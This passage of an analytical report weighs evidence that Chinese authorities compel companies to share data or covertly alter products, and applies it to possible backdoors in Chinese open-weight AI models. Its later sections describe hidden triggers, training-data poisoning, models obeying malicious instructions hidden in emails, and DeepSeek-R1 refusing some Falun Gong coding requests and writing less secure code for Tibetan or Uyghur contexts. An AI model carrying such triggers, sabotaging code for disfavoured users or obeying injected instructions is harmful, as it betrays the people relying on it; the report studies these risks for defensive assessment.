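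That account comes from only one former official and concerns ordinary criminal cases. It does not establish what Tencent would do for the MSS, or whether the company could start recording a particular user's messages once an officer asked. Tencent also holds other useful information, such as the identity behind an account.

Tencent can examine some WeChat content as it passes through its servers. For *We Chat, They Watch* (2020), researchers at the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab sent politically sensitive files between accounts registered outside China, then found that WeChat blocked the same files between accounts registered in China. WeChat had evidently analysed the foreign users' files and used the results to censor Chinese users. The researchers also asked Tencent for the data it held on them, but its answers did not clarify how it used international users' data for censorship.

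Foreign WeChat users had no way to notice the analysis of their files in normal use, so Citizen Lab's finding supports the claim that Chinese censorship duties can shape a product in ways foreigners do not see. Tencent had to censor its Chinese users and may have found foreign users' files a convenient source of examples. The experiment does not show that an official asked for this design, so the case is not a known example of a covert change that the state ordered.

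Police seem to have had easier access to Alibaba. China Economic Review summarizes a Wall Street Journal report that officers used an office at the company to request data for their investigations. One former employee recalled handing over data when police wanted to know who had posted content related to terrorism: "They came to me and asked me for the user ID and information." The account, which comes from unnamed insiders, describes a routine arrangement in which officers could get user data by asking for it.

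### The ByteDance allegations

The most dramatic claims about access to a Chinese company's data have the weakest support. Yintao Yu, a former head of US engineering at TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, sued over a 2018 dismissal that Yu called retaliation for complaints about illegal conduct. In a June 2023 filing, Yu alleged that a Communist Party committee inside ByteDance's Beijing offices could see all the company's data, including that of American users (Rosenblatt, 2023, *This was a backdoor*). The committee allegedly had this access through its presence in the company and a "god credential" that bypassed the company's access controls. Yu claimed to have seen logs showing that committee members used the credential in 2018 to identify and locate protesters in Hong Kong.

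ByteDance called the allegations in the lawsuit "baseless". It also denied that Party members had access to American users' data, Soo reported for the Associated Press in *Communist Party tracked Hong Kong protesters via ByteDance data*.

Yu's credibility then suffered badly in court. ByteDance argued that Yu had signed agreements to arbitrate such disputes, and Yu claimed that the signatures were forged. At a hearing in October 2024, a witness turned out never to have seen a statement that Yu had offered in the witness's name. The judge dismissed the case that December after finding that Yu had fabricated evidence and lied under oath, according to Courthouse News' *TikTok whistleblower asks Ninth Circuit to vacate sanction order*. The Ninth Circuit dismissed Yu's appeal as moot in *Yu v. Gao* (2026) because Yu had already taken the claims to arbitration, and it left the lower court's order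 standing. In May 2026, it refused to rehear the appeal.

The claim depends heavily on the word of Yu, who stood to gain money from the lawsuit, and a judge has found that Yu lied in the same case. The false evidence concerned employment contracts, and no court has ruled on whether the credential existed. Even so, the claim deserves very little weight unless documents or other witnesses support it.

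In December 2022, ByteDance admitted that employees, some of them in China, had obtained journalists' TikTok data while trying to find the source of leaks. The incident makes Yu's claim more technically plausible, but ByteDance was pursuing its own interests, and nobody has shown that officials were involved.

### Pressure without an intelligence law

No available evidence in these cases shows an official relying on Article 7 of the National Intelligence Law. The Yahoo notice predates the law by 13 years. Jin told colleagues at Zoom that they had "to follow local law" without naming one, and when the company's lawyers asked for the paperwork behind the Tiananmen requests, Jin answered that there was none. By Jin's account, officers would show their identification but refused to leave copies. Officials have obtained data and removals without Article 7, but its absence from the record doesn't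 prove that nobody has invoked it, because an agency might well do so orally and in secret.

The power to stop a company from operating is probably the most useful of the alternatives. Blocking Zoom had little downside for the government and led the company to promise compliance in writing within about two months. Regulators can do the same to domestic companies. In April 2018, they ordered ByteDance to shut Neihan Duanzi, a popular app for jokes and videos. The company's founder, Zhang Yiming, apologized publicly the next day, promised to strengthen the Party's role in the company, and said it would expand its content review team from 6,000 to 10,000 people. In July 2021, days after the ride-hailing company Didi listed its shares in New York, the CAC had app stores remove its app, which returned about 18 months later. AI companies are vulnerable to the same pressure because they need official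 approval to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public.

These cases are all public, and the demands behind them mostly concerned content, data security or control of a market. A regulator can announce that it has closed an app for vulgarity, and other companies learn from the example. If the state punished a company for refusing to plant a backdoor, it would have to give a false reason. It could easily find one, because most large companies have broken some rule, but other companies would learn nothing from the punishment unless they knew the real reason.

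Party committees give officials a channel inside companies. The Party's rules require a branch wherever at least three members work, and Chinese company law obliges firms to support the branch's activities. Branches hold study sessions and recruit members. Their power in private companies varies widely. A committee's secretary may be a senior executive who can pass on an official's wishes without a formal request. No public case shows a committee ordering a hidden change to a product.

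Shareholdings can give the state a more formal kind of influence. In 2021, a company controlled by state bodies, including a fund linked to the CAC, bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and appointed one of its three directors. A 1% holding would not normally come with a board seat. State investors have taken similar stakes in subsidiaries of Weibo and Alibaba. ByteDance says the stake has no effect on its business outside China. A director can question managers about content and learn whom to approach, but need not know how engineers train a model. The shareholding therefore matters more for censorship than for tampering, because a government would want as few people as possible to know about tampering.

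The state can put pressure on individuals by detaining them. In February 2023, Bao Fan, a banker who had arranged deals for many of China's largest technology companies, disappeared. Days later, his firm announced that he was cooperating with an investigation by "certain authorities". Nobody has suggested that investigators wanted access to a product, but executives throughout the industry saw that a famous colleague could disappear without a public charge, and they would remember it if a security officer asked them for a favour.

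Officials have also reportedly restricted travel by people who work on AI. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that the authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States, partly because they might reveal confidential information. The Information, a technology news site, reported soon afterwards that some DeepSeek employees had to surrender their passports. Both reports relied on unnamed sources. One obvious purpose of the restrictions is to keep American companies from hiring these people. But they also make it harder to refuse an order, because the only clear way Yang found in the Huawei debate to escape an intelligence agency's requests was to leave China.

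### When Alibaba and Tencent said no

Chinese companies do sometimes resist. In September 2019, the Financial Times reported that Alibaba and Tencent had refused to give customers' loan data to Baihang Credit, a credit-scoring company backed by the central bank. Affiliates of Alibaba and Tencent were among eight private firms that each held 8% of Baihang, and an industry association under the central bank's guidance held the remaining 36%. The two companies had a strong commercial reason to refuse, because lenders who could see their data could have competed for their best borrowers.

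Neither company refused in public. The talks were private, and outsiders can't easily tell how much was refusal and how much was bargaining over terms. A company that wants to resist in China rarely says so. It can delay, send incomplete data, cite customers' privacy or look for support in another part of the government.

Ant, Alibaba's financial affiliate, resisted sharing its credit data for about two years. In October 2020, Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, criticized financial regulators in a speech, and he then stayed out of public view for nearly three months. In November, regulators stopped Ant's share sale, which would have been the largest in history, days before trading was due to begin. They ordered Ant to reorganize and pressed it to share the data. In September 2021, Ant's consumer-loan service, Huabei, announced that it had begun supplying data to the central bank's credit database.

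The credit data was only one reason for this campaign. Officials also worried about Ant's risky lending and the market power of internet companies, and they disliked Ma's speech, so the halted share sale should not be read as a penalty for Ant's refusal the year before. But Ant eventually shared the kind of data it had reportedly withheld, and its resistance had worked only until the leadership took the matter seriously.

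A company that can resist the central bank may still be unable to resist the MSS, because the differences between the two situations mostly favour the ministry. Ant knew what the central bank wanted, could discuss it with lawyers and other firms, and could hope that officials elsewhere preferred a successful national company to a complete credit database. An MSS request would be secret, which rules out most of those allies, and the ministry can detain the person who refuses. The central bank also wanted a continuing supply of valuable commercial data, whereas the MSS typically wants one user's records, which few companies would risk a fight to protect.

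Like the credit dispute, a request to tamper with a model would threaten the core of the company's business. Managers would probably ask whether hacking the intended target would be enough, or appeal to officials who want Chinese AI to succeed abroad. Quiet bargaining is therefore more likely than instant obedience or open refusal. The credit case is only weak evidence about who would win. It shows that large companies can delay an official demand, but that higher officials can intervene and suddenly end the delay.

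Alibaba quickly promised to improve after its Log4j penalty, which suggests that it resists only demands that would hurt its interests. Counting all the requests a company has accepted would therefore overstate its willingness to accept one that would hurt it.

### Buying data instead of demanding it

Chinese agencies also pay hacking contractors for data. In March 2025, US prosecutors charged two MPS officers and eight employees of i-Soon, the contractor whose leaked chats mention the Tianfu Cup. The indictment covers hacking from about 2016 to 2023 and has not been tested in court, since all ten defendants remain at large. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Charges 12 Chinese Contract Hackers and Law Enforcement Officers*, i-Soon charged between about $10,000 and $75,000 for each email inbox it broke into, and sold or tried to sell stolen data to at least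 43 MSS and MPS bureaus.

Sometimes an agency ordered a particular break-in. At other times, i-Soon stole data on its own initiative and looked for a buyer. The targets included a large American religious organization, news organizations, the New York State Assembly, and the foreign ministries of Taiwan, India, South Korea and Indonesia. Most of this involved no compulsion, because i-Soon's managers were willing to sell.

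The prices show roughly how much the power to compel companies is worth to the agencies. An officer can get the contents of a Chinese email account almost free by serving a notice, as the Beijing bureau did with Yahoo, but may have to pay tens of thousands of dollars for an inbox at a foreign ministry, where whoever runs it can't be compelled. This market is therefore good evidence that Chinese agencies want data beyond the reach of their laws. We can infer little from it about whether they compel companies within reach, because they would need contractors for foreign targets either way.

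Besides the indictment, evidence for the market comes from a large collection of i-Soon's internal files that someone published in February 2024. The files include contracts and complaints about low pay, and they describe the same kind of business. Few other parts of Chinese intelligence work have left such a detailed record, perhaps partly because i-Soon had many customers and unhappy employees. An agency that planned to alter an AI model would have good reason to avoid a contractor like that.

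Chinese agencies may also use technology companies to process what the hackers steal. US officials told Foreign Policy that intelligence agencies required companies such as Alibaba and Baidu to analyse stolen data, according to an account of the magazine's investigation on SOFREP, a military affairs website. The officials said the agencies and companies were in contact "daily". Both companies now make AI models, so this would be one of the most direct examples of leading AI developers doing intelligence work on demand. However, the public evidence is thin because it depends on what US officials told the magazine. The state would also have supplied the data, so a company could do the work without touching its customers' products.

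An agency that wanted a hidden trigger in a Chinese model could also pay a contractor to hack the developer or poison its training data, without having to compel the company.

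## Alleged tampering with Chinese hardware and software

Other accusations are that somebody secretly altered a Chinese product. Compulsion, infiltration or hacking could explain such a case, but there are also two more ordinary explanations. The company may have altered the product for profit, or careless engineers may have left a security hole that looks deliberate. A case is a precedent for compelled tampering with an AI model only if a company or employee altered the product on the state's orders.

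### A Huawei update in Australia

The most serious accusation concerns Huawei. In December 2021, Bloomberg reported that in 2012 Australian intelligence agencies had traced an intrusion into a phone network to a Huawei software update. The update looked legitimate but contained code that made the equipment record all the communications passing through it and send them to China. After a few days the code deleted itself. The agencies concluded that Chinese spies had infiltrated the ranks of the technicians who maintained the equipment for Huawei.

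Nearly two dozen former national security officials confirmed the breach to Bloomberg. They had learned of it in briefings from Australian and American agencies between 2012 and 2019, and seven of them described the evidence in detail. Michèle Flournoy, a former senior US defence official, confirmed the tampered update on the record. Two other Americans, Mike Rogers and Keith Krach, would not discuss the incident but said that governments had evidence of China manipulating Huawei equipment through updates.

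The sources were mostly passing on the findings of one investigation, so their number adds less support than it would if they were independent. Their accounts can show that Australian officials believed the story, but not that it was true. Six of them said that American agencies found a similar attack through Huawei equipment in the United States the same year. That would be valuable independent support, but they gave no details.

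The investigators reached the infected equipment too late and found only fragments of the code, so they reconstructed the attack from informants and intercepted conversations. The code's self-deletion would explain why nobody has a full sample, but without one, outside experts have nothing to test.

Two of Bloomberg's sources had heard that the network belonged to Optus, Australia's second-largest mobile operator. Optus said it had "no knowledge of the alleged incidents". TPG, which now owns Huawei's other main Australian customer from that period, said there was no such malware in its network. These denials are some evidence against Bloomberg's account, because investigators would probably have needed the operator's help to examine infected equipment. But an operator might have promised to keep the matter secret, and the Australian agency responsible says it leaves any public comment to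 the companies it assists.

Huawei replied that nobody had ever produced "tangible evidence" of intentional wrongdoing. The company's *Media Statement on the Bloomberg Report* adds that Huawei equipment rejects altered updates and that Huawei's service engineers cannot access or compile source code. If so, a few technicians could hardly have carried out the attack alone. Bloomberg's account is then less likely, but if it is true, the spies probably had help from someone with more access.

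Bloomberg found no evidence that Huawei's leaders knew of the attack. As the officials described it, the attack was therefore infiltration. Zhong Lun's opinion that no law could make Huawei install a backdoor does not address infiltration. The attack would count as compulsion only if a technician had helped because refusing was too dangerous. The officials did not explain how the spies came to be among the technicians.

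An earlier Bloomberg story about Chinese tampering is disputed. It reported in October 2018 that a Chinese military unit had arranged for factories to add tiny spy chips to circuit boards for Supermicro, an American server maker. The story said middlemen offered factory managers bribes and, if those failed, threatened them with inspections that could close their plants, which would clearly be compulsion. But Supermicro, Apple and Amazon firmly denied the story, American and British officials said they had no reason to doubt the denials, and nobody has publicly produced one of the chips.

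### Vodafone's routers in Italy

Another Bloomberg report, which TechCentral republished in April 2019, is better documented and has a more ordinary explanation. It draws on Vodafone's internal security papers from 2009 and 2011. Vodafone found that Huawei's home routers in Italy ran telnet, a protocol for controlling devices remotely, and told Huawei to remove it. Huawei said it had fixed the problem, but testers could still start the service. Huawei then refused to remove telnet completely, because it needed it to configure and test the routers, but offered to switch it off afterwards. Bryan Littlefair, then Vodafone's chief information security officer, wrote that Huawei had agreed to remove the code, then tried "to hide it", and was now refusing to remove it.

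Both companies rejected the suggestion of spying. Vodafone said that telnet was not accessible from the internet and that it had found no evidence of unauthorized access, according to Reuters' *Vodafone found security flaws in Huawei equipment in 2011, 2012*. Huawei called telnet a "maintenance and diagnostic function" common across the industry. Both said that Huawei had fixed the flaws at the time, but people involved in the discussions told Bloomberg that flaws remained after 2012 and also affected Vodafone's networks in Britain, Germany, Spain and Portugal.

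Stefano Zanero, a computer security professor in Milan, told Bloomberg that the flaws had "all the characteristics of backdoors", including a tendency to reappear in later versions. But flaws would also reappear if a manufacturer carelessly reused old code. The documents Bloomberg describes contain no evidence of a request from the Chinese state. The telnet service was probably just bad security. If Littlefair was right that Huawei tried to hide it, that was commercial misconduct.

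### What British inspectors found

Britain examined Huawei's products much more thoroughly than Vodafone did. In 2010, under an agreement with the government, Huawei opened an evaluation centre in Banbury where security-cleared staff inspect the code of equipment for British networks. An oversight board that includes British intelligence officials published seven annual reports on the centre's work between 2015 and 2021.

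The HCSEC Oversight Board's reports became steadily more critical of Huawei. In its *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 1st Annual Report*, the board concluded that the risks to national security had been "sufficiently mitigated". By 2018, it could offer "only limited assurance" of this, according to its *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 2017 Annual Report*. The next report listed "several hundred vulnerabilities and issues" found in 2018, according to Reuters. In 2021, the board saw "no overall improvement" in Huawei's software engineering and security over three years, Total Telecom reported.

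The inspectors did not report finding a deliberate backdoor. According to the South China Morning Post, the 2019 report attributed the flaws to poor "basic engineering competence and cybersecurity hygiene", and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre did not believe Chinese state interference had caused them. The 2020 report again found no sign of intentional sabotage or of use in espionage, according to SC Magazine's *UK says Huawei coding quality still falls short*.

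Inspectors could have missed a backdoor, though. They read source code, but the equipment runs a compiled version, and for years they could not confirm that the two matched, so Huawei could have shipped different software from what they read. Capacity Media reported that Huawei eventually promised "binary equivalence" for all carrier products it sold in Britain from December 2020, meaning that compiling the inspected code should produce exactly the software Huawei ships.

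A deliberate flaw can also look like a mistake. Inspectors who found one would report it, Huawei would repair it, and people might never learn it was planted. A few of the several hundred flaws could have been planted. But a spy agency had less need to plant flaws when it could use so many accidental ones.

The Banbury centre would also have had little chance of catching an attack like the one in Australia, which arrived in a later update and lasted only days. An intelligence service that knew about the inspections would have had good reason to avoid tampering with British equipment. The centre's work is therefore fairly good evidence against a permanent backdoor in the products Huawei sold to Britain, but not much evidence about temporary changes aimed at customers elsewhere.

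Rogers told Bloomberg that the intelligence services of the countries that banned Huawei had all "pored over the same material". Britain eventually joined those countries, but in 2015 its oversight board was satisfied that the risks were under control, and in April 2019 the government still planned to allow Huawei into less sensitive parts of its 5G network. If British officials had seen the Australian evidence by then, they either doubted it or thought they could manage the risk.

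### The African Union's headquarters

China paid for and built the African Union's $200 million headquarters in Addis Ababa and handed it over in January 2012. Six years later, the French newspaper Le Monde reported that servers there had sent data to Shanghai every night between midnight and 2 a.m. for five years. A search of the building had also found microphones in desks and walls. An Algerian team had found a hidden way into the Chinese-supplied computers, according to a summary of the article in Asia Times.

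Le Monde relied on anonymous African Union sources. The Financial Times later confirmed the data theft, according to The Strategist's *The African Union headquarters hack and Australia's 5G network* (2018). A former African Union official also told Reuters (2020) that Le Monde's article was accurate. China's foreign ministry called the article "utterly groundless and ridiculous", and the African Union also denied it.

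The African Union's denial is weak evidence, because the union depended on Chinese technicians to keep its network running. The former official told Reuters that "attacking the Chinese" would be "a very bad idea" for the organization. Le Monde reported that the union had bought new servers and declined China's offer to configure them, which suggests that its staff took the problem seriously.

The Strategist identified Huawei as the main technology supplier. Huawei's marketing material had said its system held "all computing and storage resources" in the headquarters' data centre. After the accusations, Huawei said that core business data was not stored or processed on its equipment, that the African Union's staff controlled it, and that Huawei had no access to the data. These descriptions are hard to reconcile but do not show that Huawei took part in a theft. The Strategist also mentions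 an insider, incompetence and servers outside Huawei's responsibility as possible explanations.

Outside hackers are another possibility. In January 2020, Japan's Computer Emergency Response Team warned the African Union of unusual traffic between its network and an internet domain linked to a Chinese hacking group, according to Reuters. Technicians traced the traffic to the basement of an older building, where the hackers had rigged servers to steal footage from security cameras. The hackers hid the theft in the normal flow of data during business hours and paused at lunchtime. Whoever took data from the new building could have gained access the same way.

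China probably spied on the headquarters, since people familiar with the building confirmed the story to more than one news organization. But the Chinese state was also paying the builders, so it could have had microphones installed without compelling a company that sells to the public. It is unclear whether any supplier altered a product.

### GoldenSpy

The evidence of a hidden change is much stronger for Chinese tax software. In April 2020, the security company Trustwave examined the network of a technology firm that had recently opened offices in China. The firm's Chinese bank had told it to install Intelligent Tax, a program from Aisino. The program worked as advertised, but two hours after installation it silently downloaded a backdoor, which Trustwave's *The Golden Tax Department and the Emergence of GoldenSpy Malware* describes in detail.

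GoldenSpy let a remote operator run any program with the highest level of access to the computer. It ran as two copies that restarted each other, and it stayed on the computer after a user uninstalled the tax software. It communicated with different servers from those the tax software used.

Aisino and Baiwang were the only companies authorized to provide software for China's value-added tax system. The FBI's *Chinese Government-Mandated Tax Software Contains Malware, Enabling Backdoor Access* (2020) reports that an American pharmaceutical company found a backdoor in Baiwang's software in April 2019. Both providers' software contained similar malware, which makes it less likely that a lone rogue employee was responsible.

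The Chinese government mandated the tax software, but no one has shown that it mandated the malware, as the FBI's title could suggest. The FBI noted that a state-owned enterprise with links to the Chinese military's signals intelligence department supervised both providers. Trustwave's Brian Hussey told CyberScoop that GoldenSpy had "the traits of a nation-state attack". But Trustwave said in its report that it did not know who was behind GoldenSpy or whether Aisino was a willing participant.

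The way GoldenSpy was removed suggests that a supplier was involved. Within days of Trustwave's report, the tax software's own update service delivered a program that erased all traces of GoldenSpy, according to SecurityWeek. The FBI's *Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures Associated with Malware within Chinese Government-Mandated Tax Software* (2020) describes further removal programs, each better disguised than the last. The FBI noted that neither provider had acknowledged the problem. The simpler explanation is that Aisino or a subcontractor removed the malware, although hackers who had broken into Aisino might also have been able to use its update service.

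GoldenSpy also carried the digital signature of Chenkuo Network Technology, which had announced a "big data cooperation" with Aisino two months before the earliest known version of the malware. Chenkuo may have wanted the data for commercial reasons, and Trustwave knew of no attack that used GoldenSpy. The software was certainly changed in secret, and a supplier was probably involved, but the public evidence does not establish whether the state ordered the change.

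### Suppliers that hackers compromised

In September 2020, American prosecutors unsealed charges against five Chinese members of a hacking group known as APT41. The US Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Zhang Haoran* (2019) alleges that the hackers broke into software companies and added malicious code to their products, which the companies then unknowingly distributed to customers.

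The US Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Jiang Lizhi* (2020) alleges that the group encrypted some of its code so that it would unlock only on chosen victims' computers. Other customers could install the same software and notice nothing, much as most users of a backdoored AI model would never type its trigger.

The software companies were victims, but the state's role is unclear. The second indictment gives profit as the conspirators' common goal, and they also demanded ransoms and used victims' computers to mine cryptocurrency. One defendant allegedly boasted of being "very close" to the MSS, and agreed with an associate that this gave protection "unless something very big happens". The Justice Department stopped short of saying that the group worked for the government, according to The Record's *U.S. Ramps Up Pressure on Chinese Hackers With New Charges*, although one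 prosecutor called its members "proxies".

Hackers have since altered other companies' updates. WIRED's *New Supply Chain Attack Hit Close to 100 Victims* describes a group that hijacked updates to Cobra DocGuard, a Chinese-made security program, to reach about 100 computers, mostly in Hong Kong. In February 2026, the developer of Notepad++, a free text editor from outside China, disclosed that hackers had redirected some users' updates for months in 2025. Security researchers thought the Chinese state was probably behind the attack.

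### Hidden features without a known order

Companies sometimes tamper with their own products for money. In March 2023, Google suspended the Chinese shopping app Pinduoduo from its app store after finding malware in versions distributed outside the store. CNN reported that the company had set up a team of about 100 people to find and exploit flaws in Android phones, partly to learn more about its customers and rivals. The team at first targeted users in rural areas and small towns to reduce the risk of exposure. Pinduoduo denied that its app was malicious. The case suggests that a large Chinese company can organize covert changes to its product, but that a project on that scale is hard to keep secret.

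In January 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA warned of a backdoor in patient monitors made by Contec, a Chinese company. The monitors sent patient data to a fixed internet address belonging to a university, and could download and run files from it without checking them. Claroty, a security company, then found the same address in the monitor's manual, as the one hospitals should assign to their own central server. Claroty concluded that the feature was probably a dangerous design, not a hidden backdoor.

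Reuters reported in May 2025 that American experts had found undocumented communication devices in some Chinese solar inverters, which connect solar panels to the grid. Such devices could let someone bypass a power company's firewall. The report relied on two unnamed sources and did not name the manufacturers, and China's embassy in Washington objected to what it called smears. A manufacturer might have installed the devices for maintenance and failed to list them, but there is too little public evidence to know whether that happened.

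### How many cases pass a strict test

The strict coding counts a case only if public evidence confirms a hidden change to a product, the involvement of the supplier or its staff, and compulsion by the state. The lenient coding counts any case in which a credible source reported a hidden change and compulsion remains a reasonable explanation. GoldenSpy and the similar malware in Baiwang's software count as one case, and the suppliers hacked by APT41 count as another.

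| Case | Evidence of a hidden change | Best explanation | Strict: confirmed | Lenient: possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei update, Australia, 2012 | Former officials' accounts; no public sample | Infiltration, if the account is true | No | Yes |
| Supermicro circuit boards, reported 2018 | Unnamed sources; no public sample | Unclear; may not have happened | No | Yes |
| Vodafone Italy, 2009–2012 | Internal documents about telnet | Bad security, perhaps with commercial misconduct | No | No |
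| African Union, 2012–2017 | Several unnamed officials | State spying; supplier's role unknown | No | Yes |
| GoldenSpy, found 2020 | Malware samples | Supplier or subcontractor; motive unknown | No | Yes |
| Suppliers hacked by APT41, charged 2020 | Indictments | Hacking | No | No |
| Cobra DocGuard, reported 2023 | Security researchers' analysis | Hacking | No | No |
| Pinduoduo, 2023 | Malware samples and employees' accounts | Commercial misconduct | No | No |
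| Contec monitors, 2025 | Software analysis | Bad security | No | No |
| Solar inverters, 2025 | Two unnamed people | Unclear | No | Yes |
| Notepad++, disclosed 2026 | Developer's disclosure | Hacking | No | No |

None of the 11 cases passes the strict test, and five pass the lenient one. GoldenSpy comes closest to passing the strict one, because anyone can examine the malware and only evidence of a state order is missing. A document or witness from inside Aisino could change how the case is coded. The Australian case would need more evidence, because outsiders have neither the altered update nor an explanation of why any technician helped. The five cases that pass the lenient test are an upper limit for this list. They don't give a rate of tampering, which would also depend on how many companies nobody has accused and how many cases remain secret.

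## What has been found in Chinese open-weight models

Unlike the alleged changes to routers and tax software, the political controls in Chinese AI models stem from a published order. In July 2023 the CAC and six other agencies issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which took effect that August and require companies to control what their chatbots tell the Chinese public about politics. Some of that control remains in the models that foreigners download.

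### The content rules and what they leave in the weights

Article 4 of the measures requires AI services to adhere to "core socialist values", the Party's official list of ideals. It also bans content that could incite subversion, endanger national security or undermine national unity, according to *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), a study by the American security company CrowdStrike. If a service could sway public opinion, its provider must pass a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the CAC. Officials may inspect the service, and the provider must then explain its training data and algorithms. A 2024 technical standard requires the model to refuse at least 95% of a list of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a list of acceptable ones.

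The measures cover services offered to the public in mainland China. They exempt organizations that develop or use a model without offering it to the public there. *What's in America's Code?* (2026), a study by the American defence contractor Booz Allen, therefore overstates the rule when it claims that Chinese law requires "all AI models" to reflect socialist values.

A company can comply by putting a filter around its chatbot or by training the model itself to refuse. The filter stays on the company's servers, but anyone who downloads the model's weights also gets the trained refusals. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot run chatbots in China and also publish weights, so foreign users can encounter behaviour that the measures required only for a domestic service.

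CrowdStrike observed this in DeepSeek-R1, running the raw weights with no outside filter. The model refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, while Western models almost always complied. For some of the refused requests, R1 planned the whole program in detail in the reasoning it writes before answering, then replied only that it could not assist.

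The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing centre at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has measured political slant as well as refusals. It found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking matched about 26% of Communist Party talking points when answering in Chinese but 7% in English, so testing only in English would have missed most of the effect.

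The state's content rules require nearly every large Chinese developer to change its models in this way. The change is not a backdoor, because the rules are public and the refusals are easy to provoke. Users can train much of it away, although the companies do not publish exactly how they trained the refusals.

The content rules show that a Chinese regulator can affect the weights of models used abroad without invoking an intelligence law. A developer's compliance with these rules, like its compliance with ordinary data requests, is weak evidence that it has also planted something secret in its models.

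### What American government tests measured

CAISI's 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek was the first large American government test of Chinese models to become public. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that CAISI ran three DeepSeek models on its own machines and compared them with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) reports that DeepSeek's most secure model was on average 12 times as likely as the American models to follow malicious instructions meant to divert it from the user's task. DeepSeek's models also gave four times as many inaccurate or misleading answers to politically sensitive questions.

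The malicious instructions in such a test come from an outsider, who might hide them in an email that the model reads for its user. A model that obeys them is dangerous to use as an agent, but criminals can exploit the weakness as easily as the MSS can. Poor or hurried safety training would explain it. Like the sloppy code that British inspectors found in Huawei's equipment, the weakness is useful to a spy agency but is no sign that one asked for it.

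In 2026 the centre has concentrated on what Chinese models can do. It tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and placed it about eight months behind the leading American models, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. CAISI writes that it set out to assess the "capabilities, security, and safeguards" of GLM-5.2, from the Beijing company Z.ai (formerly Zhipu). In July, CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute tested the hacking ability of Moonshot's Kimi K3. Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, a test of how far a model can get in building a working attack, and outperformed GLM-5.2, which CAISI describes as the most cyber-capable open-weight model as of June.

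None of these scores would reveal much about a planted trigger, because the tests are unlikely to contain it.

A former State Department official, writing in Just Security, calls the US government's testing of Chinese models "slow and sporadic". The official says that CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release in January 2025, but that the results "languish[ed] internally for months" because the Commerce Department's leaders could not decide what to do with them. The official cites the Kimi K3 assessment, which took days, as proof that testing can go faster.

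### Political words and insecure code

The finding that most resembles a trigger came from CrowdStrike in November 2025. Its researchers gave 50 programming tasks to DeepSeek-R1 and varied one sentence of irrelevant background, such as who the customer was or where it was based. They ran each task five times with each of 121 versions of the sentence, for a total of 30,250 prompts per model.

When the prompt included no background, 19% of R1's answers contained vulnerable code, roughly in line with the 16% that Lawfare notes for a Western open model. When the prompt mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet, that share rose to 27.2%. CrowdStrike describes this as an increase of almost 50%, but it is 43%. R1 also produced significantly less secure code when prompts mentioned Uyghurs or Falun Gong.

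In a follow-up, the researchers asked R1 to build a website for a Uyghur community group. The site worked but did not check who was logged in, so a stranger could open the administrator's page and see users' data. The site R1 built for a football fan club also had flaws, but they were much milder.

The Tibet figure is the largest measured and probably exaggerates the effect. CrowdStrike collected only 250 answers for each version of the sentence, running 50 tasks five times. If we treat the answers as independent, chance alone would produce a rise that large about once in 70 comparisons. CrowdStrike made 120 comparisons with the baseline, so we would expect one or two rises this large even if the wording had no effect. The effect is still probably real, because the weaker code clusters around subjects the Party dislikes.

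Another AI model graded the code, and it agreed with a human expert on 91% of a sample of 85 answers. If its mistakes were equally common in both groups, they would make a difference between the groups harder to detect and would be unlikely to create one.

CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code, though it says it lacks the information to settle the cause. A reader could still suspect sabotage, since the victims would be groups that the Chinese state persecutes and monitors. CrowdStrike instead suggests that training R1 to give politically acceptable answers taught it to associate words such as "Uyghurs" with something bad, and that this worsened its unrelated work. In a similar effect, which researchers call emergent misalignment, training a model to misbehave in one narrow way can make it misbehave in others.

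The two explanations predict somewhat different evidence.

| Feature | If political training had a side effect | If someone planted a trigger | What CrowdStrike found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength | Modest and erratic | Strong and dependable | 19% rising to 27.2% |
| Words that set it off | Many related political subjects | Probably a rare phrase that few people would type | Tibet, Uyghurs, Falun Gong |
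| Kind of flaw | Assorted bad code | A flaw the attacker knows how to use | Exposed passwords, missing logins, code that does not run |
| Refusals | Common | Unhelpful, because a refusal delivers no flaw | 45% for Falun Gong |

The evidence in each row fits a side effect better than sabotage, though a clumsy saboteur could have produced much the same results. DeepSeek also trained a smaller American model on R1's answers, and that model often showed even stronger bias. A diffuse political attitude could easily spread through ordinary answers, but a trigger tied to one rare phrase probably would not, because the phrase would seldom appear in them.

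The cause makes little difference to someone who runs software for a Tibetan organization, and CrowdStrike's advice to test a coding assistant in the setting where it will be used is sensible either way. The study is weak evidence for estimating model tampering, but it proves that a Chinese model can carry a harmful conditional behaviour for ten months after release before anyone reports it publicly.

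### Do Chinese models sabotage American users?

Booz Allen made a broader claim in May 2026, based on a test of whether four Chinese models and one American model, Claude Opus 4.6, wrote worse code for the US government. When the prompt mentioned a government agency, the vulnerability score of Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder rose by 130%, MiniMax M2.5's by 20% and DeepSeek V4-Pro's by 5%. Kimi K2.5's score did not change, and Claude's fell by 18%.

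Booz Allen says it has no proof that anyone introduced the flaws on purpose, and that it did not see the models insert backdoors. It still recommends banning the Chinese models from government work and critical infrastructure. The company is a large government contractor that offers AI model testing, so it stands to gain if officials take the warning seriously.

The results make a general order from Beijing less likely. Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software* points out that Kimi, whose developer is under the same laws as Alibaba, had the lowest overall vulnerability score of the five models, below the American one. Differences in how each company trained its model could easily produce a spread from 0% to 130%. An order to Alibaba alone would also fit the results, but a single American model is not enough to show how much such scores normally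 vary.

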